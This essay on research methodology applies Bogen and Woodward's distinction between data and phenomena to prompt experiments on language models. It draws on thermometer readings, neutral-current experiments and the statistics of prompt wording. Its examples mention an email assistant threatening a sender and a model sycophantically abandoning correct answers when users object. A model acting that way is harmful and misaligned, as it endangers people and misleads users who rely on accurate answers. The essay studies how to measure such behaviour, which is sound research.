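# Data and phenomena in experiments on language model behavior

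## What is the difference between data and phenomena?

The philosophers of science Bogen and Woodward (1988) drew the distinction between data and phenomena in *Saving the Phenomena*. Data are the public records that an experiment produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs or test scores. Phenomena are stable features of the world, such as the melting point of a metal, and scientists use data as evidence for them. Bogen and Woodward argued that theories mostly explain phenomena, contrary to the common view that theories explain what people observe, and that scientists don't need a theory of why each record came out as it did.

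The question now matters in practice to people who study language models. A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The text a person gives it is called the prompt. Sampling means repeatedly drawing the next piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set in training, and a checkpoint is one fixed version of those weights. Suppose someone asks a model to summarise an email and it produces a threat against the sender. The threat may come from a lasting tendency of that checkpoint, from an odd phrase in the prompt, or from an unlikely draw. One output is not enough to tell which, so researchers cannot yet say whether there is anything for a theory to explain.

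### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward took their main example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose view they opposed. In his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*, Nagel had listed the melting of lead at 327 degrees Celsius among the laws about observable things. Bogen and Woodward reply that an experimenter observes a series of thermometer readings, which differ from one another, and that nobody observes lead melting at 327 degrees.

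They describe a standard method for measuring the melting point of lead. The experimenter puts finely powdered lead in a thin capillary tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading as soon as she sees the tube change colour. Even with a very thin tube, there is some space between the lead and the sensor, so the two are never at quite the same temperature. She may also miss the first moment of melting, however closely she watches. The purity of the sample and the state of the thermometer affect the reading too. If she repeats the measurement with the same equipment and the same lead, her readings will vary slightly.

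Woodward later put this into a formula. Let M be the true melting point and d_i the i-th reading. Then

d_i = f(M, u_i)

where u_i stands for all the other causes that act on that reading, and f for the way in which they combine with M. In the simplest case the other causes just add an error, positive or negative:

d_i = M + u_i

Five invented readings of 327.1, 327.9, 327.3, 327.8 and 327.4 have a mean of 327.5, which is not one of the readings. In the additive case, the mean of the readings equals M plus the mean of the errors, so it is close to M when the errors nearly cancel. Bogen and Woodward list assumptions under which one can expect this: the causes of error operate independently, are roughly equal in size, are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, and have effects that add. The readings then follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and their mean is a good estimate of the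 melting point. The experimenter reports the mean with its standard error, which measures how far a mean of that many readings would typically fall from M. For these five readings the standard error is about 0.15 degrees, and taking four times as many readings would roughly halve it.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose the thermometer runs two degrees high. Every reading goes up by two and the mean becomes 329.5, but the standard error stays the same. Taking more readings would make the experimenter more confident in the wrong number. Or suppose the scale stops at 327.6, so that the two highest readings both come out as 327.6. The errors then no longer simply add, because the instrument cuts some of them off, and the mean drops to 327.4. Bogen and Woodward therefore assume that the equipment works properly and that there is no systematic error, meaning error that pushes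 all the readings the same way. The readings alone do not establish either assumption.

Scientists apply a theory only after they have an estimate. Lead melts when its crystal structure changes in a characteristic way, and a theory of that structure can explain why this happens at about 327 degrees, but not why the third reading was 327.3. Explaining that reading would require accounting for the sensor, the gap, the impurities in that sample of powder and the experimenter's eyesight, and the fourth reading would need a different explanation.

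Woodward (1989) points out in *Data and Phenomena* that claims about data and claims about phenomena also go wrong in different ways. Errors in data are mostly slips, such as a misread dial or two digits swapped when recorded, but they also include fraud. A claim about a phenomenon can be false even when the data are recorded correctly, because the experimenter overlooked another cause or analysed the data badly. With claims about phenomena, people worry about artifacts, which are apparent effects that come from the experimental setup and not from the phenomenon they are supposed to show.

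### Two detectors and one weak force

Lead is an easy case because nobody doubts that it has a melting point. Bogen and Woodward's other main example concerns a phenomenon whose existence was disputed.

Neutrinos are particles without electric charge. They interact only through the weak force, one of the four fundamental forces, and nearly all of them pass straight through the earth. Occasionally one strikes a proton or neutron. In the 1960s most physicists believed that such a collision always turns the neutrino into a muon, a charged particle, in a process called a "charged current". A theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which unifies the weak force with electromagnetism, implies that the neutrino can also remain a neutrino, in a process called the weak neutral current. Two groups detected this second process in 1973, one at the European laboratory CERN and one at the National Accelerator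 Laboratory (NAL) in Illinois, now Fermilab.

The CERN group fired neutrinos into Gargamelle, a large bubble chamber full of liquid freon. The liquid boils along the path of any charged particle, and cameras photograph the trails of bubbles. A neutrino leaves no trail, so a charged current shows up as a short shower of tracks from the struck particle plus the long straight track of the muon, and a neutral current as the shower alone. A stray neutron can also produce a shower without a muon. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) recounts that neutrino experiments of the 1960s had often recorded such showers, and that physicists attributed them to neutrons. The historian Galison (1983) adds in *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* that the CERN group at first attributed the showers in its own photographs to neutrons too. The same photographs later counted as evidence for neutral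 currents.

Bogen and Woodward give the CERN data as approximately 290,000 photographs, of which roughly 100 seemed to show neutral currents. Hasert, Kabe and colleagues in the CERN group (1973), in *Observation of Neutrino-Like Interactions Without Muon or Electron*, report 83,000 pictures taken with neutrinos and 207,000 taken with antineutrinos. They found 102 candidates in the first batch and 64 in the second, so the total is 166 and "roughly 100" fits only the neutrino run. These counts also depend on the group's choices, since it accepted only showers above a minimum energy and inside a region of three cubic metres.

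After subtracting the estimated background from their counts, Hasert and colleagues put the ratio of neutral to charged currents at 0.21 ± 0.03 for neutrinos and 0.45 ± 0.09 for antineutrinos. Like the figure of 327.5 for lead, each ratio is calculated from many observations and can't be read off any single photograph. These ratios, rather than individual photographs, can be compared with the theory. If the events are neutral currents, both ratios fit a single value, between 0.3 and 0.4, of a quantity in the theory called the Weinberg parameter.

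The NAL detector had almost nothing in common with Gargamelle. Its front part consisted of tanks of a liquid that gives off light when charged particles cross it, with spark chambers in between to record tracks. Its rear part used thick blocks of magnetised iron, which muons can penetrate and most other particles cannot. Galison explains that a bubble chamber gives fine detail on each event but records indiscriminately, so people must search vast amounts of film. The NAL designers accepted less detail in return for a detector that stored an event only when its electronics fired and was expected to yield about a hundred times as many neutrino interactions a day. In what Bogen and Woodward call a crucial run, 8 of approximately 330 records counted as evidence for neutral currents. That figure covers only one run, and in a July 1973 letter quoted by Galison, the physicist Carlo Rubbia was already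 claiming about a hundred unambiguous events at NAL.

Galison also reports that in the original NAL design, the electronics stored an event only if a muon reached the rear of the detector. Neutral-current events produce no muon, so they would have occurred in the detector without being recorded. The group added a different trigger after Weinberg pressed Rubbia to look for neutral currents.

### Why theories aim at phenomena

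Many causes shaped each CERN photograph. Bogen and Woodward mention the properties of the neutrino beam, the shielding, the dimensions of the chamber and the liquid in it, the way tracks form, and the timing that coordinated the beam with the chamber and the cameras. Some interactions were never photographed, and some photographs had too many extraneous tracks to be usable. Most of these causes are local factors, which shape the data but are peculiar to one setup.

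Even if somebody worked out how all of them combined to produce the CERN pictures, the explanation would be of little use at NAL, where the records depended on scintillating liquid, spark chambers and iron. NAL would need its own explanation, and so would the next laboratory. These explanations would have little in common except the neutral current, which would be one cause among dozens in each. Bogen and Woodward think that theories are meant to explain phenomena mainly because explaining data would produce many separate local explanations, whereas explaining a phenomenon allows a theorist to concentrate on what stays the same from one setup to the next.

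The argument relies on a demanding notion of explanation, which they call systematic. A systematic explanation shows in detail how an outcome depends on general principles or mechanisms. The statement that gases obey the gas law "because of their molecules" is true but explains very little. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann started from assumptions about how molecular speeds are distributed and about the laws that govern collisions, and derived an approximation to the law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. A systematic explanation need not involve equations. In Woodward's example from biology, researchers can trace how changes in the structure of haemoglobin alter the amount of oxygen that blood carries.

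Such explanations also tend to unify different phenomena. Nineteenth-century physicists explained reflection, refraction, diffraction and polarisation with a few assumptions about light as a wave. Data are hard to explain this way because each record has so many unrelated causes. Woodward adds that even in classical and quantum mechanics, only a very small number of systems have equations that anyone can solve exactly. An item of data usually involves several processes that fall under different theories, and knowing each theory does not tell a physicist how to combine them.

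Bogen and Woodward still accept the ordinary remark that a neutral current explains a certain photograph. They call this a singular causal explanation, which names one cause and leaves the rest of the mechanism open. I read them as claiming only that data rarely get systematic explanations and that scientists seldom feel the lack of them.

Experimenters put up with such messy records to get enough data. Both groups could have looked for neutrinos that scatter off electrons, a simple process with little background, but it is so rare that it would have yielded too few events for reliable statistics. They mostly relied on collisions with protons and neutrons, which physicists understood less well but which happened far more often. Data must be plentiful, easy to classify, and visible to people. Meeting those demands usually takes an elaborate apparatus, which adds its own causes to those that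 produce the data.

Data are evidence for phenomena, which in turn are evidence for theories. The photographs are evidence that neutral currents exist, and the existence of neutral currents is evidence for the theory of Weinberg and Salam. Someone who argues from a single photograph straight to the theory skips the step that involves most of the experimental work and most of the opportunity for error.

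### A warning sign, and a false alarm

If a phenomenon is stable and not tied to one apparatus, different procedures ought to be able to detect it. Bogen and Woodward therefore say in a footnote that we should suspect an artifact when an alleged phenomenon appears in only one very specialised body of data, or when its characteristics vary greatly with the details of the detection procedure. A detection procedure here is how an investigator gets from the world to a recorded result. They expect the rule to hold outside physics too, for instance for the psychological functions of the frontal lobes.

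The rule is sensible, but their own example shows how it can mislead. In the summer of 1973, the NAL group had more events without muons than it could explain, with a ratio to charged-current events of 0.42 ± 0.08. Some muons might have left the front of the detector at wide angles and missed the rear, so two of the group's leaders, David Cline and A. K. Mann, had the apparatus rebuilt with a muon detector closer to the front. To make room, a 13-inch steel plate replaced the four feet of iron that had been used to stop everything except muons.

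The neutral currents then seemed to disappear, and many in the group concluded that they did not exist. This caused great anxiety at CERN, where the discovery was already public. Fragments from the collisions were in fact getting through the thinner plate and registering as muons, which made neutral currents look like charged ones. The group took months to resolve the problem. According to Galison, an early estimate put the leakage at 13 per cent, less than half the value that the group eventually found.

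The effect was real even though it varied drastically with the detection procedure. This supports Bogen and Woodward's caution in treating such variation only as grounds for suspicion. Woodward's 1989 paper adds the rule that a genuine phenomenon should become easier to detect as the method improves. That seems right too, but the NAL physicists believed that they had improved their method. The rule helps only to the extent that we know which changes are improvements, and finding that out can be as hard as finding the phenomenon.

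The agreement between CERN and NAL was good evidence because the main possible source of error was stray neutrons at CERN and escaping muons at NAL, and two unrelated faults would be unlikely to imitate the same new process. The groups' judgements were less independent than their detectors, though. Woodward notes that the Americans knew of the coming CERN announcement when they first decided in favour of neutral currents, and Galison reports that news of the American results helped persuade the CERN group to publish.

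### Woodward's corrections of 2011

Woodward revisited the account and its critics in *Data and Phenomena: A Restatement and Defense* (2011). He kept the distinction between data and phenomena but withdrew or softened some related claims from the earlier papers.

The 1988 paper claimed that theories typically do not explain or predict data, which Woodward later came to regard as an overgeneralisation. The paper had already acknowledged an exception in early astronomers, who built theories to predict what people would see in the sky, with or without a telescope. Case studies in each field are needed to determine how often theories explain data. The distinction between data and phenomena still holds despite a fair number of exceptions, because it rests on their different roles.

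He also allowed that phenomena may be observable. In 1988 he and Bogen had said that most of them are not, in any interesting sense. That claim was natural for neutral currents but less so for other phenomena, such as the melting of lead, which anyone can watch. Something is a phenomenon because it recurs across settings and is the sort of thing a theory can explain, and whether it can be observed was probably never the right test.

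The most important correction for anyone using the account is the last one, that every inference from data to a phenomenon needs empirical assumptions beyond the data. To infer lead's melting point, the experimenter has to assume that the errors largely cancel, which is a claim about her thermometer and technique that could be false. She can test it, for example by measuring a substance whose melting point she already knows, but then she relies on that known value and on the thermometer behaving the same way with both substances.

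## What are the data and the phenomena in a prompt experiment?

Nobody seems to have worked out in print how Bogen and Woodward's distinction applies to prompt experiments. *The interplay of data models and theories in machine learning*, by Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, probably comes closest. It discusses the distinction for machine learning as a scientific tool, where a model helps scientists study something else. In a prompt experiment, researchers study the model itself, as the experimenter studied the lead. Applying the distinction to that case goes beyond anything Bogen and Woodward claimed.

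Machine learning researchers also use "phenomenon" differently from Bogen and Woodward. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena* (2025) defines deep learning phenomena as surprising observations that seem to conflict with what researchers expect of neural networks. One example is grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after memorising its training examples. For Bogen and Woodward, a phenomenon need not be surprising. The melting of lead is an unsurprising phenomenon, and a surprising observation may turn out to be an artifact.

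### The terms of the formula

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. She asks the model for the boiling point of ethanol, and it gives the right figure. She then objects, for example by writing "I don't think that's right", and records the reply. She scores the reply 1 if the model switches to a wrong answer and 0 if it keeps the right one.

In a prompt experiment, d_i in Woodward's formula, d_i = f(M, u_i), is the i-th logged reply together with its score. Like a bubble chamber photograph, the log is a record that anyone can check. M is the tendency to switch, the disposition that the researcher claims to measure. A disposition is a property that shows under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility shows when somebody drops it. u_i covers everything else that affects the score.

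Many factors contribute to u_i. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) describes a 2024 study in which Takemoto reported that GPT models had human-like moral preferences, such as a preference for saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg later changed the two options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. The judgements also changed when the instruction to answer in one word was rephrased as a polite question.

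Many prompts include worked examples to show the model what the task is. According to Lin, reordering these examples or making other trivial changes, such as adding spaces or changing punctuation, has shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though typical shifts are smaller. Lin also cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's scores on a personality questionnaire varied less across thousands of prompt variations than scores vary between people. He suspects that the questionnaire was familiar from the training text, which would make the answers stable for an uninteresting reason. The effect of a prompt's wording can therefore be very large or very small, and researchers can't tell in advance which it will be.

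Other local factors are less visible. The system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, may differ between conditions. Companies update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it, so someone who collects data in March and again in September may be comparing two checkpoints with the same name. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt for later ones, so a first answer produced by chance can look like a settled opinion. The scoring rule is another local factor. If the researcher's program counts every reply containing "sorry" as a switch, it will also count "Sorry, but I'm confident that it's 78 degrees".

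With lead, the experimenter could reasonably hope that the other causes added only small errors to M. In a prompt experiment, the other causes often vary with the treatment. Lin describes work by Gui and Toubia, who used a model to simulate shoppers and varied the price of a product. When the prompt gave a price of 8 dollars instead of 5, the model answered as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. The simulated demand curve was implausible because purchases at first rose as the price increased. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt caused a different distortion by drawing attention to them. Telling the model what the experiment was varying restored plausible curves, but Lin notes that this may change the decision process under study.

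In that experiment, the assumed background was a confounder. It changed whenever the price changed, so averaging over more runs could not have removed its effect.

### Four claims from the same log

Lead has one melting point at a given pressure, but a checkpoint has a separate probability of switching, p(x), for each prompt x. This probability is defined with the sampling settings and the scoring rule held fixed. If the researcher's claim concerns one exact prompt, M is p(x). If it concerns a range of prompts, M has to summarise many values of p(x), usually by their average, and the researcher must decide which prompts belong to the range and how much weight each gets.

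It is easy to forget to specify a range of situations, because people talk about a model's tendencies as they talk about the properties of a metal. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) defines behaviour as the patterns of action that arise from the interaction between an agent and its environment. On that definition, the claim "this model tends to switch" is incomplete unless it specifies the situations in which the model tends to switch.

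Researchers can use one log of replies to support at least four claims of increasing breadth.

| Claim | What M stands for | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint usually switches after this exact prompt. | The output distribution for one prompt | The runs are independent, the weights and settings stay the same, and the scoring rule classifies the replies correctly. |
| This checkpoint tends to switch when users object. | The average over a range of prompts | The tested prompts represent that range. |
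| Models of this family tend to switch when users object. | A tendency that related checkpoints share | The tested checkpoints represent the family, including versions that nobody tested. |
| Language models tend to switch when users object. | A tendency that very different models share | Whatever causes the switching in the tested models is present in other models too. |

Each claim also needs the assumptions in the rows above it.

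The claim about one exact prompt is the safest. If the researcher has the model's weights, and the first word of the reply determines the score, she can read p(x) directly from the model's output probabilities without sampling. But it is doubtful that p(x) for a single prompt is a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense. Anyone with the same weights and settings can reproduce it, which counts in its favour, but it belongs to one setup. Like the average reading of one thermometer on one tube of lead, it is a solid fact that no theorist would set out to explain.

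Most researchers want to claim at least that the checkpoint behaves a certain way when users object, and a large number of runs can make that claim look much better supported than it is.

### One wording or twenty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher samples 1,000 replies to "I don't think that's right" and that the model switches in 900 of them. Her estimate is 90 per cent. For n independent runs, the standard error of a proportion p is

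√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 1 percentage point. She can be fairly confident that the checkpoint's true rate for this sentence lies between 88 and 92 per cent.

Now suppose she writes 20 wordings of the same objection and samples 50 replies to each, which again makes 1,000 runs. The average rate is 55 per cent, and the rates for the individual wordings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Since she has 20 wordings, the standard error of the average is 25/√20, or about 5.6 points, and the plausible range is roughly 43 to 67 per cent.

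These results don't conflict, because 90 per cent is how often the checkpoint switches after one particular sentence, while 55 per cent is how often it switches on average after objections like these twenty. A wording with a 90 per cent rate is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so a researcher could easily have started with one by chance. If she chose it because its results were striking, 90 per cent would be an even more misleading estimate of the average.

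The formula for lead needs one more term to handle this. Let d_kj be the score of run j with wording k:

d_kj = M + w_k + e_kj

M is now the average rate over the whole range of wordings, w_k is the distance between that average and wording k's own rate, and e_kj is the chance variation of a single run. The terms add up by definition here, because w_k is simply whatever distance there is. If τ is the standard deviation of the w_k, σ that of the e_kj, K the number of wordings and n the number of runs per wording, then

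standard error of the average = √(τ²/K + σ²/(Kn))

Extra runs per wording reduce only σ²/(Kn), which is already tiny in this example. With a million runs for each of the 20 wordings, the standard error would fall from 5.6 points to about 5.4. If the researcher instead spread her original 1,000 runs over 200 wordings, with five runs each, the standard error would fall to about 2.2.

With a single wording (K = 1), the formula gives a standard error of about 24 points for the claim about objections in general, but the researcher would report 1 point. She couldn't have discovered the larger error from her 1,000 replies, because they all came from one wording and so contain no information about how much results differ between wordings.

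She could make a similar mistake with the 20 wordings by pooling all the replies and treating them as 1,000 independent observations. That would give a standard error of 1.6 points, less than a third of the right value. Lin warns against a related error, analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 human participants. He accepts that repeated runs in fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's output distribution for that prompt. So 1,000 is the sample size for a claim about that exact prompt, but not for broader claims.

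Even a correct average can hide a split between two groups of wordings. Ten wordings with rates near 80 per cent and ten with rates near 30 would have the same average of 55 and nearly the same standard deviation. None of them would produce a rate close to 55, and the obvious next step would be to find out what separates the two groups. Researchers who publish the rate for each wording let readers see such a split.

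Averaging also does not remove an error that all the wordings share, just as averaging repeated readings does not correct a thermometer that runs two degrees high. Suppose the researcher put the same system prompt before every objection, and this prompt raises the rate by 10 points. The average over other system prompts would then be 45 per cent, but her standard error would still be 5.6.

### Why wordings count as a sample

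Psychologists met this problem long before language models. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised the statistical methods used in research on language and memory. Suppose a psychologist times 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. If her analysis treats the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as the only words of interest, her result applies only to those 40 words. She can't conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because she may have picked unusually easy nouns. Statisticians say that she has treated the words as a fixed effect, when her conclusion requires treating them as a random effect, that is, as a sample from a larger set.

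Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to compare tests that treat only the people or only the words as a sample with tests that treat both as samples. In extreme cases the simpler tests found a difference where none existed at least ten times as often as they should have, so a test designed to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time would give them at least half the time. When the words varied little, the stricter tests became very conservative and so were liable to miss real differences.

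A quarter of a century after Clark's paper, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that psychologists had changed their analyses because of it without properly understanding either the problem or the solution. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the complaint to psychology as a whole. He argues that researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they plainly mean to generalise over them. As a result, they make sweeping verbal claims that have little connection to the quantity their statistics estimate.

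In the switching experiment, the wordings of the objection correspond to Clark's words. If the researcher writes that "the model abandons correct answers when users object", her claim covers wordings she never tried, so her uncertainty has to include the differences between wordings. The question about the boiling point of ethanol is also a stimulus. Testing twenty wordings of an objection to that one question doesn't show what would happen with questions about history, so a claim about correct answers in general also requires a sample of questions.

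The 20 wordings aren't a random sample. The researcher made them up, probably in her own style, and nobody has a list of all possible objections to draw from. It also isn't clear what belongs on such a list. "That seems off to me" makes much the same objection as "I don't think that's right", but "My professor says that's wrong" adds an authority and could fairly count as a different treatment. The 5.6 points therefore apply only to wordings of the kind she wrote. Going back to one wording doesn't solve this problem, because to claim a general rate of 90 per cent, give or take 1, she would have to assume that τ is zero, meaning that wording makes no difference. The reversed moral preferences make that a poor default assumption.

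Sometimes it is right to test only one wording. A company that sorts customers' emails with a single fixed prompt needs to know how well that prompt works, so other phrasings are irrelevant. Only the emails vary, so the company needs a good sample of them.

Lin arrives at a similar restriction with what he calls a dual-validity framework. It combines the questions of what a score means and what conclusions a study's design supports, which psychologists have tended to treat separately. He distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is high when the same prompt gives similar results on different occasions, from parallel-forms reliability, which is high when different prompts with the same meaning give similar results. A thousand runs of one wording can establish only test-retest reliability. Lin therefore holds that researchers must often limit a causal claim to the form "Under this exact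 wording, manipulation X affects output Y". To make a broader claim, they have to show that the effect holds across variants of the prompt, a step he considers essential and says researchers rarely take.

The framework doesn't specify how many variants are enough. The standard error is a partial guide, since the researcher can keep adding wordings until it is small enough for her purpose.

### Repeatable outputs and internal measurements

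Some researchers try to remove variation by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how random the model's choices are. An option with probability p_i at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T) at temperature T. Suppose that a single word decides the answer and that switching has a probability of 60 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of switching is 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69 per cent. This probability approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero, where the model always picks the most probable word.

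Repeated runs then give the same reply, apart from small technical irregularities, and the standard error falls to zero. But the researcher has still tested only one wording, and her estimate has moved from 90 to 100 per cent, further from the average of 55 per cent across wordings. She has also lost information, because wordings that had switch rates of 51 and 99 per cent now both produce a switch every time. Lin compares this stability to that of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which steadily shows its maximum reading. He adds that the most reliable setting may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

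Setting the temperature to zero lets other people reproduce a run and removes chance differences between conditions. A researcher can also run all 20 wordings at temperature zero and count how many produce a switch. If 12 do, then switching is the more probable answer for 60 per cent of the wordings. That is a different M from the average probability of switching, and the two values can be far apart.

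Researchers may also hope to avoid depending on prompts by measuring the disposition inside the model. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained such a probe on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that its success did not carry over to negated ones. Later work overcame many of these problems, but this case resembles the switching experiment because the training sentences were a sample from a larger set, and the first sample was too narrow.

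Friedman and Duede also argue that a probe's success in separating true from false sentences is consistent with either belief or acceptance. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change the stakes and the evidence and see how the model behaves, which again requires a range of situations.

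### From one checkpoint to language models in general

A claim about a model family must also account for variation between checkpoints. Suppose the researcher tests three checkpoints and their average rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error for the family is then about 15/√3, or 8.7 points, and testing more wordings will do little to reduce it. The 15 is itself a rough estimate, because it comes from only three checkpoints.

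She must also decide which models count as one family. A shared brand name is weak evidence, because a company can sell quite differently trained models under one name. Lin says that evidence of a model's reliability expires with each new version. That is sensible as a rule about what to check, but it may be too strong as a prediction, since he also reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months across two versions.

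Different models may also respond to different wordings, so one phrasing might make model A look more prone to switching than model B, and another might reverse the order. Cherep and colleagues cite a parallel from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Voelcker and colleagues found that changing between two seemingly equivalent versions of a task altered both how well standard algorithms performed and how they ranked.

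A claim about language models in general is the hardest to support, because it covers models with other designs and training, including some that nobody has built yet. The available models are a poor sample of these. Developers train on overlapping text and copy each other's methods, so ten models that behave alike may provide much less evidence than ten independent cases would. In the switching experiment, an obvious possible cause is training models to produce the answers that human raters prefer. Many developers do this, and Lin cites evidence that it can make models agree too readily with users. If this is the cause, the tendency to switch may be weak or absent in models without this training, however many chat models show it. The researcher would then do better to claim that training on human ratings makes models more likely to abandon correct answers. She could test this by comparing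 checkpoints from before and after that training, with the same sample of wordings for both.

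## Can one striking output be enough?

The switching experiment needed many wordings because the researcher wanted to know how often a model gives way. Some claims need less evidence than this, and others need more. Suppose she asks a model for a ten-sentence story in which the first letters of the sentences spell "lighthouse", and the model writes one. She might conclude that the model can write such a story, that it usually does so when asked, or that it plans a text before writing it.

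One authentic log is enough to show that a model can produce an output. The log is authentic if the checkpoint produced this text from the recorded prompt and nobody edited the result. The claim is weak, because a model sampled at temperature 1 normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. The claim becomes interesting when the output is very unlikely to be an accident. If the first letters were random, ten of them would spell "lighthouse" about once in 141 trillion stories. A single log is also enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, so one threat from an email assistant matters to its developer even if nobody knows how often such threats happen.

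The claim that the model usually succeeds is about its success rate, and one success is weak evidence about a rate. A model that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time will still sometimes succeed on its first try.

The claim about planning is even harder to establish, and a perfect success rate wouldn't be enough. The model could succeed every time by starting each sentence with the next letter of "lighthouse", without a plan for the rest of the story. To show that the model plans, the researcher has to rule out this simpler explanation.

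A single thermometer reading isn't enough to determine the melting point of lead, but physicists have sometimes taken a single record very seriously as evidence that something exists.

### The Aachen electron

Besides showers without a muon, the Gargamelle group at CERN looked for a much rarer sign of neutral currents, a lone electron moving along the beam. A photograph of one would suggest a neutral current because the group's beams consisted almost entirely of muon neutrinos or their antiparticles, which under the older theory could knock an electron out of an atom only at a negligible rate. Haidt (2018), in *The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents*, recalls that the group's scanning rules had a separate class for such events, so the physicists had decided what to look for before they found it.

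Around the end of 1972, a scanner in Aachen noticed an unusual photograph and recorded it as a muon with a photon. According to Galison, Franz Hasert, a student checking the scanners' work, recognised that the supposed muon was an electron. The picture soon reached the physicist Helmut Faissner, who thought it a textbook example of what the group had been expecting for months. He also thought the crucial point was the background, meaning the number of similar pictures that other processes would produce. The particle's identity was hardly in doubt, because its track spirals and it gave off a photon, which then turned into an electron and its antiparticle (CERN, *The First Neutral Current Event*). The group still had to find out where the electron came from.

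Hasert, Faissner and colleagues (1973), in *Search for Elastic Muon-Neutrino Electron Scattering*, report examining 375,000 neutrino pictures and 360,000 antineutrino pictures twice. They accepted only lone electrons with an energy above 300 million electronvolts and a direction within 5 degrees of the beam. Only the Aachen electron, found in the antineutrino film, met these criteria.

The main alternative explanation was that the beam contained a small proportion of electron neutrinos, fewer than 1 per cent. When an electron neutrino hits a neutron, it can turn into an electron through an ordinary charged-current interaction. The collision also produces a proton, but if the proton is too slow to leave a track or is captured by the nucleus, the photograph shows only the electron. The group had too few electron events to measure how often this happens, so it used the equivalent events with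 muons. In 3 of 450 such events, the muon travelled close to the beam direction and no proton was visible. Scanners missed about half of all lone muons, so the group doubled the proportion to 1.3 per cent.

Hasert and colleagues used this proportion and the number of electron neutrinos to estimate that the neutrino film would contain 0.3 ± 0.2 false events. They estimated only 0.03 ± 0.02 for the antineutrino run, where electron neutrinos were about ten times rarer.

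If rare events occur independently and the expected number is b, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−b). This is about 3 per cent for the antineutrino film, and Hasert and colleagues put the probability that their event was background below 3 per cent. For the neutrino film, the probability of at least one background event would have been 26 per cent. The same photograph would therefore have been far weaker evidence if it had come from the neutrino film, even though it would have looked identical.

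D. H. Perkins, a physicist in the group, saw the picture at New Year 1973 and estimated the background in the 100,000 pictures scanned so far at less than 0.01 events. He recalls in CERN Courier's *Neutral currents* (2003) that this convinced him that neutral currents existed, but that he would have been less confident had he known that 14 times as much film would yield only two more events. At the rate implied by the first event, 1.4 million pictures would contain about 14 events, but the group found three. The first event was good evidence that the process occurs, even though it gave a poor estimate of the rate.

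*Evidence for the leptonic neutral current reaction* (1976) reported three events against an expected background of 0.44 ± 0.13, and gave a 1 per cent probability that background explained all three. Scaling the 1973 background estimate up to 1.4 million pictures gives only about 0.12. The beam and the selection may have changed too, but the difference is a reason not to treat a background estimate as exact.

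Galison reports that the photograph changed the group's priorities at once, but that the group spent almost seven months studying the background before publishing. By February 1973 another member, André Rousset, was citing the photograph in a request for two more runs of a million pictures each. Perkins thought that even three events could hardly establish a new process, and that the first one mattered because it encouraged the group to pursue the showers.

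### Counting the attempts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the phenomenon is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain output appears in 5 per cent of runs if the phenomenon is real and in 0.1 per cent, from other causes, if it is not. A researcher plans one run, and the output appears. This result is 50 times as likely if the phenomenon is real (5/0.1). If she had put the odds that the phenomenon is real at 1 to 100, they are now 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

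Now suppose a colleague shows her the same output, and she knows only that it appeared at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the phenomenon is real, at least one appearance was almost certain. But rival causes alone would produce at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, which changes odds of 1 to 100 to roughly 1 to 63.

| Attempts | At least one hit if the phenomenon is real | At least one hit otherwise | Likelihood ratio |
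|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

The output text is the same in every row. A reader who sees only that text can't tell which row applies, so the number of attempts is part of the evidence.

She would learn even more from the full count. If the phenomenon is real, 1,000 runs should produce about 50 hits, whereas rival causes should produce about one. Exactly one hit in 1,000 is therefore overwhelming evidence against a phenomenon with a 5 per cent rate. If a colleague shows her the hit but leaves out the 999 failures, she will see only weak evidence for the phenomenon.

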